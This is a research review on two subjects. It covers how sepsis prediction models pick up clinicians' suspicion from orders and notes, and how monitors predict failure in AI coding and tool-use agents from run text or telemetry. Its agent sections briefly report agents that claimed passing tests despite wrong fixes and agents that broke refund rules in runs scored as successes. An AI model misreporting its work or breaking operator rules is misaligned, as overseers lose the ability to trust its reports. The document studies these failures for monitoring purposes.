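If a model "predicts" sepsis on Monday using a discharge summary written the following Friday, that is leakage in the narrow sense, and the model's score is worthless. The note "cultures sent" is a harder case. If a nurse writes it at 14:00, a model that runs at 15:00 can use it, and a timestamp check won't flag it.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate problem. The information is legitimate at 15:00, but a model that depends on it may not work before a clinician suspects anything, which is when a warning would help most. The paper's remedy is to choose a recorded event that marks suspicion, such as the first culture order, and score only the predictions made before it. This is imperfect because a doctor may worry for an hour before ordering anything and check the patient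 more often in the meantime.

The problem is worst near death. Notes about a family meeting or a move to comfort care predict death extremely well because they follow from a decision the team has already made. Martin-Loeches and Cai recommend also reporting results with the last 24 hours and the last 48 hours of each stay excluded. For patients who die, however, this removes the hours when real deterioration is most likely to show.

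### Orders reveal suspicion too

Structured data have the same problem. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined how well laboratory tests predicted three-year survival among 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. It compared each test's result with the timing of the order, meaning the hour, the weekday and the time since the previous test of the same kind. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing predicted survival better than the result did. For 233 of 272 tests, having had the test was associated with survival, regardless of the result.

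Doctors seldom order blood tests at 4 a.m. for people who seem well, so the time of a test can reflect a doctor's concern. Three-year survival was 85.4% among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m., compared with 93.0% among those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% among those with a high one. The difference arises partly because night-time tests mostly involve hospital inpatients, but adjusting for the setting did not remove it.

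The amount of data is also informative. In Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues' *Hidden in plain sight* (2014), patients whom anaesthetists rated as severely ill had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients. *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction* (2026) cites an intensive care model that predicted death within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.68 from a record of which measurements were missing, without any of their values.

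Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how far clinicians' actions alone can take a model. They used 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. Besides demographic and admission details, their model saw only the items charged on the first day, so it knew that a patient had a blood culture or a chest X-ray but not what either showed. It had no vital signs, laboratory values or notes. They compared it with published models that used the full record:

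| Outcome | First-day charges | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that many models may be "looking over" clinicians' shoulders. The results support a somewhat weaker claim, because part of the performance comes from age and other details known at admission, which don't depend on anyone's suspicion. The gap for death is also larger than it looks. An AUROC of 0.95 means misranking one in 20 pairs of a patient who died and one who survived, while 0.89 means misranking one in nine. The full-record models also came from only two hospitals, with different patients. Still, a model with no measurements came surprisingly close to their performance.

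A structured baseline that includes order times and test counts already reflects much of the clinicians' suspicion, so notes can add only what it misses. If the baseline contains only vital signs, the measured gain from notes also includes suspicion that order times would have captured. That may be one reason notes add so much to such baselines.

### Scoring a model before anyone has acted

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, applied the before-suspicion test to a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems. They studied 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs of suspicion. In 85% of the septic stays, clinicians had placed at least one such order before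 the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

The team also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders.

| Predictions counted | Epic AUROC | Septic stays flagged by Epic | Epic alarms that were right | AUROC of model without orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | not reported |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | 0.60 |
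| Before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | 0.51 |

The performance of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than guessing, when only predictions made before anyone had acted were counted. The model's reliance on what doctors had already done may not explain the whole drop, because early predictions also have less data to draw on. The median septic patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when the criteria were met. The scoring rule may also have contributed. It used only the highest score from each stay, and a septic stay cut off after a few hours has fewer chances of a high score than a stay without sepsis that lasts for days.

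The comparison model helps to separate these effects. It didn't use orders as inputs, yet its performance still fell by 0.09. Epic's model fell by 0.15, so the 0.06 difference is a rough estimate of how much it gained from orders. Even this is uncertain, because nursing scores can reflect a nurse's worry.

Epic has since replaced the model with one that performs much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new model on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, and was still 0.80 to 0.90 on predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. So a sepsis model doesn't have to depend heavily on clinicians' orders.

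The size of the drop depends on how researchers set up the test. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new model silently on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts. With Sepsis-3 as the target, the AUROC was 0.89, and it did not fall when they counted only predictions made before the first order for cultures or intravenous antibiotics. This restriction excluded little, because their version of Sepsis-3 sets onset at the time of the culture or the antibiotics, so predictions made before onset already came before those events. The AUROC did drop slightly under the one definition they timed purely by signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction.

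Stopping at the first lactate order, which is not used to set the time of Sepsis-3 onset, lowered the AUROC to 0.75. Wong and colleagues found a drop of at most 0.02 for lactate, but they kept septic patients who had no lactate order before Sepsis-3 onset and counted their predictions up to onset. In Massachusetts, the AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38 even as the AUROC fell, which suggests that the restriction changed the mix of patients and not just the information available. For this reason, Yang and colleagues warn against interpreting such a difference as the contribution of clinical judgment.

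The new model also scores lower when every prediction counts separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.62 by that measure, compared with 0.86 when only each patient's highest score before onset counts.

Another approach is to study only patients whom clinicians already suspect, so that suspicion can't distinguish one from another. *Interpretable admission-stage machine learning for early Sepsis-3 identification in the emergency department* (Cantaş Türkiş and Varol, 2026) in effect did this with 1,572 Swedish patients with suspected sepsis. Its models used only values collected before antibiotics and reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77. An earlier model for the same patients had relied heavily on positive blood cultures, which doctors don't have when a patient arrives. The scores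 are lower partly because septic patients are harder to tell apart from other people who looked septic than from people with unrelated problems, such as broken wrists.

All of these tests used structured data. The nearest equivalent for notes is the COMPOSER-LLM result for patients whose doctors had already ordered cultures and antibiotics, which suggests that notes contain more than the fact of suspicion. However, five of the early-detection studies in Yan and colleagues' review counted back from the moment the patient met the sepsis criteria. In those studies, as in the Singapore study, a note written after a doctor became suspicious but before onset could pass as an early warning. Suspicion could therefore account for a good part of the reported gains, but we can't estimate how much from these studies.

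### Why diagnosis codes are a weak rival

Diagnosis codes come too late for early warning, miss many sepsis cases, and can have misleading dates. Agniel and colleagues point out that the date on a diabetes code is when the disease was diagnosed, not when it began, and that the code for a visit may depend more on reimbursement rules than on why the patient came. They cite research in which financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased new depression diagnoses.

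Some administrative data don't have these weaknesses. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues predicted death well from billing charges, which list what the staff did on the first day.

A US quality measure rewards hospitals for treating sepsis early, which, as Kamran and colleagues note, encourages clinicians to start before a patient meets the criteria. In their data, 38% of lactate orders for septic patients came from preset bundles. A lactate test, or a note that mentions one, may therefore reflect hospital policy rather than a clinician's concern about that patient.

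### When the label favors one input

To score a prediction, researchers must decide which patients had sepsis, and the record they use to decide can give one kind of input an advantage.

The clearest case in Yan and colleagues' review is a 2017 study of 634,369 nursing notes. It labelled a note as showing infection if the note described the patient as taking or being prescribed antibiotics for one, then trained a classifier to recognize infection from the same notes. Text is bound to do well at this because the labels came from the same text, though the study also checked the classifier against 200 notes that a professional had reviewed by hand. Labels based on diagnosis codes give text a less obvious advantage. Coders work largely from what clinicians wrote, so a phrase such as "likely urosepsis" can influence both the prediction and the code later used to check it. The Boston triage study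 and the Singapore study, which report the largest gains from notes, both used diagnosis codes as labels.

Other labels favor structured data. Culliton's study in Springfield defined severe sepsis partly by eight structured variables, and Sepsis-3 measures organ failure largely with laboratory values and vital signs. A model that receives those same variables can be used to track a patient's approach to the threshold. Notes improve its predictions only if they add information those variables lack, so the small gains in intensive care are somewhat more impressive than they look.

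Many sepsis labels also depend on clinicians' decisions. *Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score* counts a patient as septic only if doctors ordered blood cultures and gave several days of intravenous antibiotics, and if the discharge codes include organ dysfunction. Onset is the time of the first such order. Under this definition, a clinician who writes "will send cultures and start antibiotics" has nearly recorded the label. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their Sepsis-3 label leaves out septic patients who never received cultures and antibiotics. If a model flags a patient whose sepsis the doctors missed entirely, the evaluation counts the flag as a false alarm.

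*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. They may have suspected sepsis sooner in a questionnaire than they would on a busy ward. But if the figure is roughly right, a model that gives six hours' warning of Sepsis-3 onset may be flagging patients whom clinicians would already be treating.

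Martin-Loeches and Cai suggest defining the target by something documentation can't cause, such as a sustained fall in blood pressure. If the definition has to include a treatment, they would also require a physiological sign.

### When suspicion is still useful

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call reading a clinician's suspicion "still valuable", provided that nobody mistakes it for an independent assessment. Its value depends on who gets the alarm. If a night nurse writes "not himself, doesn't look right" and the doctor on call is looking after sixty other patients, an alarm based on that note gives the doctor new information, even though it adds nothing to what the nurse had already noticed about the patient.

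Martin-Loeches and Cai report that nurses often struggle to turn their worry into a request that doctors will take seriously, and that care often isn't escalated when a nurse is worried but a doctor is reassured. They propose scoring nurses' and doctors' notes separately to show this disagreement, which an average over all the notes would hide.

Whether acting on documented worry would save lives is a separate question. Martin-Loeches and Cai also cite an evaluation of a sepsis alert that monitored 590,736 patients. Mortality was 18.7% lower in relative terms when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. The comparison was adjusted but not randomized, so the patients who got a quick response may have differed in other ways.

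A model that relies on clinicians' suspicion also depends on them behaving as they did in the training data. At a hospital where nurses write less or doctors order fewer tests, it has less information to use. Its predictions can also lag behind a doctor's current judgment. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition, sees a normal result and rules the condition out, while the model still rates the patient as high-risk because of the order.

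Signal from clinicians' suspicion helps least with patients nobody suspects of having sepsis, because their records contain no worried remarks or culture orders. If nobody suspected sepsis in the man with the cut hand, a warning would have to come from his measurements or from any notes about his gardening, shaking and lack of urine.

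## Does the text of an agent's run predict failure better than action codes, counts and timings?

In the two closest tests so far, both from 2026, monitors that read the text of a run predicted failure better than monitors that used step counts, token probabilities or tool codes. The advantage was large in some conditions and absent in others, and it depended heavily on how researchers trained the monitor to read the text. Neither test shows that the agent's own prose caused the advantage, because the text in both also included tool outputs.

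Most of the sepsis studies reported how much adding notes improved a model that already used measurements. The agent experiments mostly compared complete monitors, so a text-based monitor may have done better because of better training or extra inputs rather than the text.

### FailFast against token probabilities and step counts

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares three monitors on the same runs of coding agents. The agents worked on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, each with tests that decide whether a fix works. The team's own monitor, FailFast, is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, while the open models it monitors have 9 to 31 billion. At each check, FailFast receives the bug report and the agent's last eight steps. Each step consists of the agent's stated thought, its command, a shortened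 version of the output, and a few tags, such as the type of error. FailFast also receives the latest step that changed the code, even if it is older.

Wang and colleagues had an agent based on the open model Qwen3.6-27B attempt every task 11 times. They trained FailFast on 350 of the tasks and tested it on 100 others, with five runs of each. Because the test tasks were not used in training, FailFast could not have memorized which of them are hard.

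*AGENTSTOP* (Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for saving battery on laptops that run agents locally by stopping runs that are likely to fail. For each step, the method uses the ten lowest token probabilities, the number of tokens, and the overlap with the previous step, but not the meaning of the text. A token's probability is how likely the model considered that token, so low values suggest that the model was unsure. Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, turn these numbers into a risk of failure. In the paper's own tests on SWE-bench Verified, the AUROC was 0.6 to 0.7 over the first ten steps. Stopping runs at step 5 would have cut the energy wasted on failures by up to 19% and lost fewer than 5% of the successes.

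The original AgentStop checks a run only once. Wang and colleagues improved it by making it check at every step, and trained it on the same runs as FailFast. The other monitor compared with FailFast only counts steps, because failed runs tend to be longer. The table gives the share of failed runs that each monitor flagged and, in brackets, the share of all tokens saved by stopping the flagged runs.

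| Agent's model | False-positive budget | FailFast | AgentStop | Step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5% | 30.5% (20.4%) | 21.0% (12.5%) | 19.8% (11.4%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25% | 68.3% (49.0%) | 54.5% (37.2%) | 50.9% (33.7%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5% | 34.7% (15.7%) | 35.1% (10.2%) | 34.7% (10.9%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25% | 72.2% (50.1%) | 62.9% (43.8%) | 57.1% (38.3%) |
| Gemma4-31B | 5% | 27.2% (14.6%) | 23.8% (10.3%) | 20.8% (10.0%) |
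| Gemma4-31B | 25% | 57.4% (32.3%) | 51.5% (27.5%) | 51.5% (27.5%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5% | 22.7% (16.0%) | not possible | 17.8% (12.0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 44.8% (37.1%) | not possible | 32.5% (30.2%) |

On Qwen3.6-27B, the model that supplied the training runs, 167 of the 500 test runs failed. With a 5% budget, FailFast caught 51 of these failures, AgentStop 35 and the step counter 33, and each monitor also stopped 16 runs that would have succeeded. With a 25% budget, they caught 114, 91 and 85, but each also stopped about 80 runs that would have succeeded, so some of the tokens counted as saved came from those runs.

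AgentStop's recall was never more than seven points higher than the step counter's, so token probabilities seem to add little predictive information beyond the length of a run, at least in this version. That makes AgentStop a fairly weak representative of structured telemetry. No monitor in this test used tool names, status codes and timings without the text, and one that did might have done better.

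FailFast also didn't clearly win 5 of its 30 comparisons with the two rivals on the open models, where the difference in recall was small enough to be chance. With a 5% budget on Qwen3.5-9B, all three monitors caught about 35% of the failures, probably because this weaker model produces some extremely long failed runs that a step counter catches just as well. FailFast still saved more tokens because its alarms came earlier. On Gemma4-31B, AgentStop did about as well as FailFast at budgets of 5%, 10% and 15%. The statistical test behind these counts assumes that all 500 runs are independent, but they are five attempts at each of 100 tasks, so some of the 25 clear wins may be less certain than they look.

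Text does have a practical advantage, because a monitor can nearly always get it. FailFast worked on three models whose runs it wasn't trained on, including Gemini 3 Flash, which Google offers only as a service. AgentStop can't run on such a model because it needs token probabilities, which the service doesn't provide. Even among open models, Pham and colleagues found that AgentStop didn't transfer between Qwen models with 30 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, in either direction.

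### How much the recent steps contribute

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of FailFast's input to see what it relied on. For this test, they trained a separate monitor on each agent model's own runs, so the figures for Qwen3.5-9B differ from those above. The table shows recall.

| FailFast's input | Qwen3.6-27B, 5% budget | Qwen3.6-27B, 25% budget | Qwen3.5-9B, 5% budget | Qwen3.5-9B, 25% budget |
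|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report and last eight steps | 30.5% | 68.3% | 39.8% | 69.1% |
| Without the recent steps | 22.8% | 56.3% | 39.0% | 62.9% |
| Without the bug report | 26.3% | 65.3% | 35.5% | 67.2% |
| With a state summary added | 31.1% | 64.1% | 34.4% | 69.9% |

Removing the recent steps usually lowered recall the most. Recall fell by 8 to 13 points with Qwen3.6-27B, depending on the budget, and by 1 to 11 points with Qwen3.5-9B. These drops are the closest the experiment comes to measuring how much the text of the run adds to prediction.

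Even without the recent steps, though, the monitor caught slightly more failures on Qwen3.6-27B than AgentStop, which had data on every step. The monitor then had only the bug report and, presumably, the share of the step limit that the agent had used, which is part of FailFast's final score. A good part of FailFast's recall therefore seems to come from how hard the task looks and how much of the step limit the agent has used.

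The state summary lists the phases the agent has gone through, how often it looped or backtracked, and how far along it is. This is structured telemetry, although FailFast receives it as text. Adding the summary lowered recall in seven of ten cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that a coarse summary distracts a monitor that can read the steps themselves. The summary may also have pushed out some of the steps, because FailFast's input is limited to 4,096 tokens. Some of the drops may be noise, since recall didn't rise or fall steadily with the number of steps included. At the 5% budget on Qwen3.6-27B, FailFast caught more failures with the last two steps (32.9%) than with the last eight, and even more with the last sixteen (37.1%).

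Unlike its rivals, FailFast was trained to predict the agent's progress as well as the final outcome. To measure progress, Wang and colleagues replayed the commands of each training run and recorded what share of the tests for the bug the agent's code passed at each point. On Qwen3.5-9B, training on progress raised recall from 35.5% to 41.7% at the 5% budget but changed it by less than two points at the looser budgets, so it probably explains little of FailFast's lead there. FailFast's final score combines both predictions with the step fraction, so its comparison with the step counter is between text plus a step count and a step count alone.

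How much the alarms help depends on how an operator responds to them. When Wang and colleagues restarted the flagged runs from scratch at the 25% budget, the share of tasks that Qwen3.6-27B solved rose only from 66.6% to 66.8%, because some restarted runs failed that would otherwise have succeeded. When the agent could inspect and reuse the stopped run's code changes, the share rose to 71.8%, for 44% more tokens. The two other open models gained 3 to 4 points. The team passed on code changes instead of a written summary because they had noticed that summaries led the agent to follow the stopped run's faulty reasoning, though they give no figures for this. If it holds up, text that helps a monitor predict failure can still mislead the agent that takes over.

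### PrefixGuard against tool and status codes

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026; figures from the September version) includes a comparison with action codes, which FailFast's test lacks. Its baseline is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. The network receives only the tool's name and status, roughly the kettle run's default telemetry without the timings and token counts. Each benchmark has between 34 and 139 combinations of tool and status.

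PrefixGuard receives a fuller record of the same step, with fields for the action, tool, arguments, result and status. On most benchmarks it also gets a reduced view of the surrounding conversation or log. It then works in three stages:

1. It counts the words and word pairs in the record, giving more weight to those that are rare in other records.
2. A small network turns the counts into a mixture of 16 event types, or 32 on the largest benchmark. Nobody defines these types in advance. The network forms them during training so that they help to predict failure.
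3. A recurrent network reads the sequence of mixtures and updates the risk of failure after every step.

Huang and colleagues trained separate versions for different horizons, from failure within the next three steps to failure at any later point. They used recorded runs from four benchmarks, which cover web browsing (WebArena), customer service (τ²-Bench), a range of tasks for agents with written skills (SkillsBench) and command-line work (TerminalBench). In the table, the first four columns of figures are for failure within three steps, and the last averages the gain over all horizons.

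| Benchmark | Chance level | LLM judge | Tool and status codes | PrefixGuard | Average gain over codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.84 | +0.22 |
| τ²-Bench | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.70 | +0.12 |
| SkillsBench | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.59 | +0.14 |
| TerminalBench | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.56 | +0.12 |

PrefixGuard had the higher AUPRC in all 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon. Since its records also contain the tool and status, the gain measures what the arguments, results and messages add to the codes.

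The fuller records also allowed earlier warnings. With false positives limited to 10%, the PrefixGuard version that predicts eventual failure flagged 88% of the failed TerminalBench runs, with an average of 62% of the run remaining. The network that used only codes flagged 99%, but with an average of 13% remaining. On SkillsBench, the codes-only network also flagged more failures (90% against 70%), but much later. An operator who wants to stop failing runs early would prefer PrefixGuard, but the codes might work as well for one who only needs to know which finished runs to check.

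The test favoured PrefixGuard in two ways. Huang and colleagues trained the baseline for three passes over the data and PrefixGuard for 24, so the codes may contain more signal than the baseline extracted. More importantly, every task in the test set also appears in the training set. TerminalBench has 89 tasks and about 24,000 training runs, or about 270 per task. File names and error messages can reveal which task an agent is working on, and a monitor can then learn how often agents fail at it. A sequence of tool names reveals much less about the task. Some of PrefixGuard's early warnings may therefore come from recognizing the task. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured performance on unseen tasks and agents.

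Other results in the paper suggest a smaller contrast between text and codes. PrefixGuard's event types are themselves codes, and they keep nearly all of the signal. When Huang and colleagues skipped the event types and gave the recurrent network the weighted word counts directly, the average AUPRC rose by only 0.004 to 0.024. When they reduced each SkillsBench step to one of the 16 event types, the AUPRC for failure within three steps was 0.56, compared with 0.59 for the usual mixture of types and 0.47 for tool and status codes. A code can evidently carry most of the signal if it reflects what happened in a step and not just which tool ran.

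The order of events mattered less than one might expect. A simpler network that averaged the words of all steps so far, ignoring their order, did at least as well as PrefixGuard in 15 of the 24 combinations, mostly at the longer horizons. Much of the signal therefore seems to be in which words occur. Someone reading the log as a narrative would also look for links between steps, such as a plan in step 2 that contradicts a result in step 1.

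Huang and colleagues also condensed the sequences of event types into diagrams with 5 to 32 states on average, which kept about 91% of the AUPRC. They added rules for a shop's agents to one of these diagrams, such as that refunds must go to the original payment method or the owner's gift card. After checking each flagged violation against the original run, they found that 21 of 265 runs scored as successes had broken a rule. A monitor trained on the benchmark's scores would learn to treat such runs as successes.

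### The same text with different readers

The LLM judge in the table above was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large general-purpose model that Huang and colleagues did not train on past runs. They tested it on a sample of 200 partial runs from each benchmark. It scored below the network that had only tool codes on all four benchmarks, and on SkillsBench it was no better than chance. The text does not explain these low scores, because the judge received the same kind of record as PrefixGuard.

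The judge did poorly partly because it had to estimate whether a run would fail within three more steps. A run that was clearly going to fail, but only after ten more steps, counted as a negative. Answering well requires a sense of when runs usually end, which a trained network learns from thousands of examples. The samples were also small, with probably only about 15 positive cases each on SkillsBench and TerminalBench.

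*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison of readers, because all of them received the same excerpts and tried to predict eventual failure. Each excerpt gave the number of steps so far and the last three steps, including the agent's reasoning, commands and output, but no task description. The StopLoss monitor is a set of small open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on runs by GPT models. The team tested it on other tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from SWE-bench Pro, a costlier benchmark, using agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

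The scores below are AUROCs calculated by comparing only moments when runs had cost similar amounts. This removes most of the step counter's advantage, so its scores near 0.5 are consistent with its respectable results in the FailFast test. The judges came from the same company as the agent's model.

| Reader | Verified, GPT | Pro, GPT | Verified, Claude | Pro, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step count only | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
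| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained (five copies) | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Best of three LLM judges | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

An untrained small model could not predict failure from the text, while Claude Opus 5 reached an AUROC of 0.75 on the same text. Testing only the weakest model would have made the text look useless, as testing only the weakest of Qin's seven encodings would have done for the sepsis notes. Training the small model worked better for GPT agents, whose runs supplied the training examples, than for Claude agents.

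The strong judges were too expensive to be of much use on Verified, the cheaper benchmark. The 425 Verified runs by GPT-5.6 Luna in the cost analysis cost $28.44 in total. Monitoring them would have cost $33.20 with the best GPT judge and $0.44 with StopLoss. On the Claude runs of Verified, Opus 5 would have avoided 16% of the agents' costs but added 45% in monitoring. The judges saved money overall only on the Claude runs of Pro, where each run is expensive, and every version of StopLoss saved more there.

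The savings from StopLoss don't show that it detects failures well. On Verified, it caught 5% of the failed GPT runs and none of the failed Claude runs. On Pro with GPT, it caught 43.5% of the failed runs, but it also stopped 27.8% of the runs that would have succeeded, although Liang and colleagues had set the threshold to stop 5% of them. Runs on Pro are longer, so they are checked more times, and each check can raise a false alarm.

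More training data can matter as much as a stronger model for reading the text. FailFast did no better when Wang and colleagues replaced its 0.6-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter one. But when they trained it on six runs per task instead of eleven, its recall on Qwen3.6-27B at the 25% budget fell from 68.3% to 57.5%, only three points above AgentStop trained on all eleven runs.

### EarlyEval: when the text adds nothing

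*EarlyEval* is the clearest counterexample to the idea that text predicts better. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, wanted to make benchmarks cheaper by stopping a run as soon as its outcome is predictable, whether that is success or failure, and recording the prediction as the score. Their monitor consists of two sets of boosted trees, one that looks for signs of success and one that looks for signs of failure. It draws on three groups of features:

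- Behavioural features, 115 in all, include counts of edits and searches, the time since the last test, repeated actions, and the types of errors that have occurred.
- Text features summarize the words of the task, the agent's actions and the feedback from the environment.
- Reference features describe the known correct solution and how closely the agent's work so far resembles it.

Shi and colleagues trained the trees on runs by other agents and tested them on an agent they had left out. On SWE-bench Verified, with 16 language models as agents, EarlyEval stopped 35% of the runs, predicted the outcome of 95% of those correctly and saved 26% of all steps. The ranking of the agents hardly changed. On TerminalBench and Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark, EarlyEval had no reference solutions and saved 13 to 25% of the steps at 89 to 97% accuracy. Its predictions of failure were more reliable there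 than its predictions of success, which were often wrong on TerminalBench and almost never made on Toolathlon.

The team removed one group of features at a time to see which mattered on SWE-bench Verified. They also replaced the trees with a small language model trained on the raw text of the runs.

| Monitor | Runs stopped | Predictions that were right | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees with all features | 34.8% | 95.0% | 26.0% |
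| Trees without text | 35.9% | 94.5% | 26.5% |
| Trees without behaviour | 23.4% | 94.7% | 16.4% |
| Trees without the reference solution | 32.1% | 93.9% | 24.7% |
| Language model reading raw text | 18.7% | 90.7% | 17.9% |

In EarlyEval, removing the text changed almost nothing, while removing the behavioural features cut the savings by more than a third. Words clearly beat codes in PrefixGuard, but the results may differ because EarlyEval's behavioural features are much richer than a tool name and a status. They include whether tests have passed, how many failed at the latest count and whether that number is falling. Default telemetry doesn't contain these facts, so software has to extract them from the text of the output. After that, the remaining words may add little.

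The text features were also crude. EarlyEval compresses each block of text, such as the entire history of actions, to 64 numbers based on word counts, which can hardly represent what an agent planned or concluded. The language model that read the raw text had only about 0.5 billion parameters and lacked the reference solution, although the tree models barely needed it. FailFast uses a language model of similar size and outperformed the methods it was tested against, but none of them had features like EarlyEval's. Nobody has yet compared FailFast with EarlyEval's behavioural features on the same runs.

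Shi and colleagues held out agents but not tasks, so their trees were trained on other agents' attempts at every test task. As with PrefixGuard, some of the accuracy may come from differences in task difficulty. A later re-test within tasks addresses this possibility.

### The agent's words or the tools' output?

All these monitors read both what the agent wrote and what the environment returned, so the gains could come entirely from error messages and test results. FailFast's eight steps combine thoughts, commands and output, and Wang and colleagues only removed them all together. StopLoss's excerpts also mix agent text with environment output. PrefixGuard keeps actions and results in separate fields, which would make it easy to leave one out, but Huang and colleagues report no such test.

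EarlyEval comes closest to separating the text of the agent's actions from the text of the feedback. Shi and colleagues removed each in separate tests. The monitor saved 25.9% of steps without the action text and 26.2% without the feedback text, compared with 26.0% for the full monitor. Removing all the text made no difference either, so these tests don't show which kind is more informative.

Two runs described by Liang and colleagues show how both text and structured telemetry can mislead a monitor. In one, an agent was fixing a bug in SymPy, an algebra library. In its recent steps, it reported that local tests had passed and that it was ready to finish. The risk score peaked at 0.55, below the alarm threshold of 0.876, but the fix was wrong. In the other, an agent working on the machine-learning library scikit-learn kept trying to recover a stuck terminal that echoed its keystrokes. StopLoss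 gave the run a risk of 0.955 and would have stopped it, although the agent went on to solve the task.

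## What can structured telemetry catch without reading the narrative?

Structured telemetry can catch failures that disrupt the pattern of steps in a run, such as loops, bursts of tool errors and sudden changes of course. It mostly misses runs in which every step looks normal but the content is wrong. PrefixGuard outperformed tool and status codes, but these are a minimal form of such telemetry, and other researchers have had better results with action sequences, counts and timings. Ordinary code can also compare an agent's figures with what its tools returned. In one direct comparison, such checks caught about as many failures as a statistical monitor, without its false alarms, but they require someone to know in advance what a correct run contains.

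### Action sequences as a small state machine

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, condense hundreds or thousands of runs into a diagram of 7 to 43 states. They build it in four steps:

1. Each message becomes one activity symbol. If the message calls a tool, the symbol is the tool's name. Otherwise it is an action label or a command, or failing that, the sender and the type of content. The datasets need between 6 and 42 symbols each.
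2. The sequences go into a tree, in which runs share a branch for as long as they take the same steps.
3. All points in the tree that follow the same activity merge into one state. In the run "user, search, edit, search, execute", both searches become a single "search" state, so the path from search to edit and back turns into a loop.
4. Transitions that occur only once drop out, unless they are the only way to leave a state.

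The diagram shows which activity can directly follow which. Whether a new run fits the diagram doesn't predict failure (the AUROC is about 0.50), because failed runs take the same kinds of steps as successful ones. The unusualness of each step is a better predictor. If 80% of past searches led to an edit, an edit after a search has a surprise of −log₂(0.80), or 0.3 bits. A step that followed only 5% of searches has a surprise of 4.3 bits. In the kettle run, the recall after the refused cancellation would probably have a high surprise.

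Cho and colleagues trained boosted trees on runs with known outcomes. The inputs included each run's average and highest surprise, how often it visited each state, how long the messages in that state were, and how many errors occurred.

| Dataset | Type of task | States | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench telecom | Customer service | 43 | 0.94 |
| WebArena | Web browsing | 25 | 0.90 |
| ATBench | Mixed, labelled safe or unsafe | 15 | 0.89 |
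| AgentNet | Desktop use | 25 | 0.89 |
| τ²-Bench airline | Customer service | 18 | 0.86 |
| SWE-agent | Coding | 25 | 0.80 |
| τ²-Bench retail | Customer service | 19 | 0.78 |
| OSWorld | Desktop use | 27 | 0.77 |
| SWE-smith | Coding, synthetic | 10 | 0.70 |

Some of the signal could just be length, as with the step counter in the FailFast test. On SWE-agent, length alone gave an AUROC of 0.659, while the structural features gave 0.790 and did not improve when length was added, so they contain information beyond length.

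It is less clear that the result is due to the state machine. In another comparison on the same dataset, a model without one used only the frequencies of activities and adjacent pairs, plus a few statistics such as variety and repetition. It scored 0.793, compared with 0.813 with the features for each state, which also included message lengths and errors. The strongest single feature was whether the run had reached the point of submitting a solution, which is known only at the end.

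The same pattern can also accompany failure in one kind of task and success in another. Failed SWE-agent runs looped back 55 times on average, compared with 25 for successful ones. On WebArena, successful runs looped back more than failed ones (9.9 times against 6.4), perhaps because exploring a website often helps. A rule that treats frequent looping as a sign of failure would work for SWE-agent but be misleading on WebArena.

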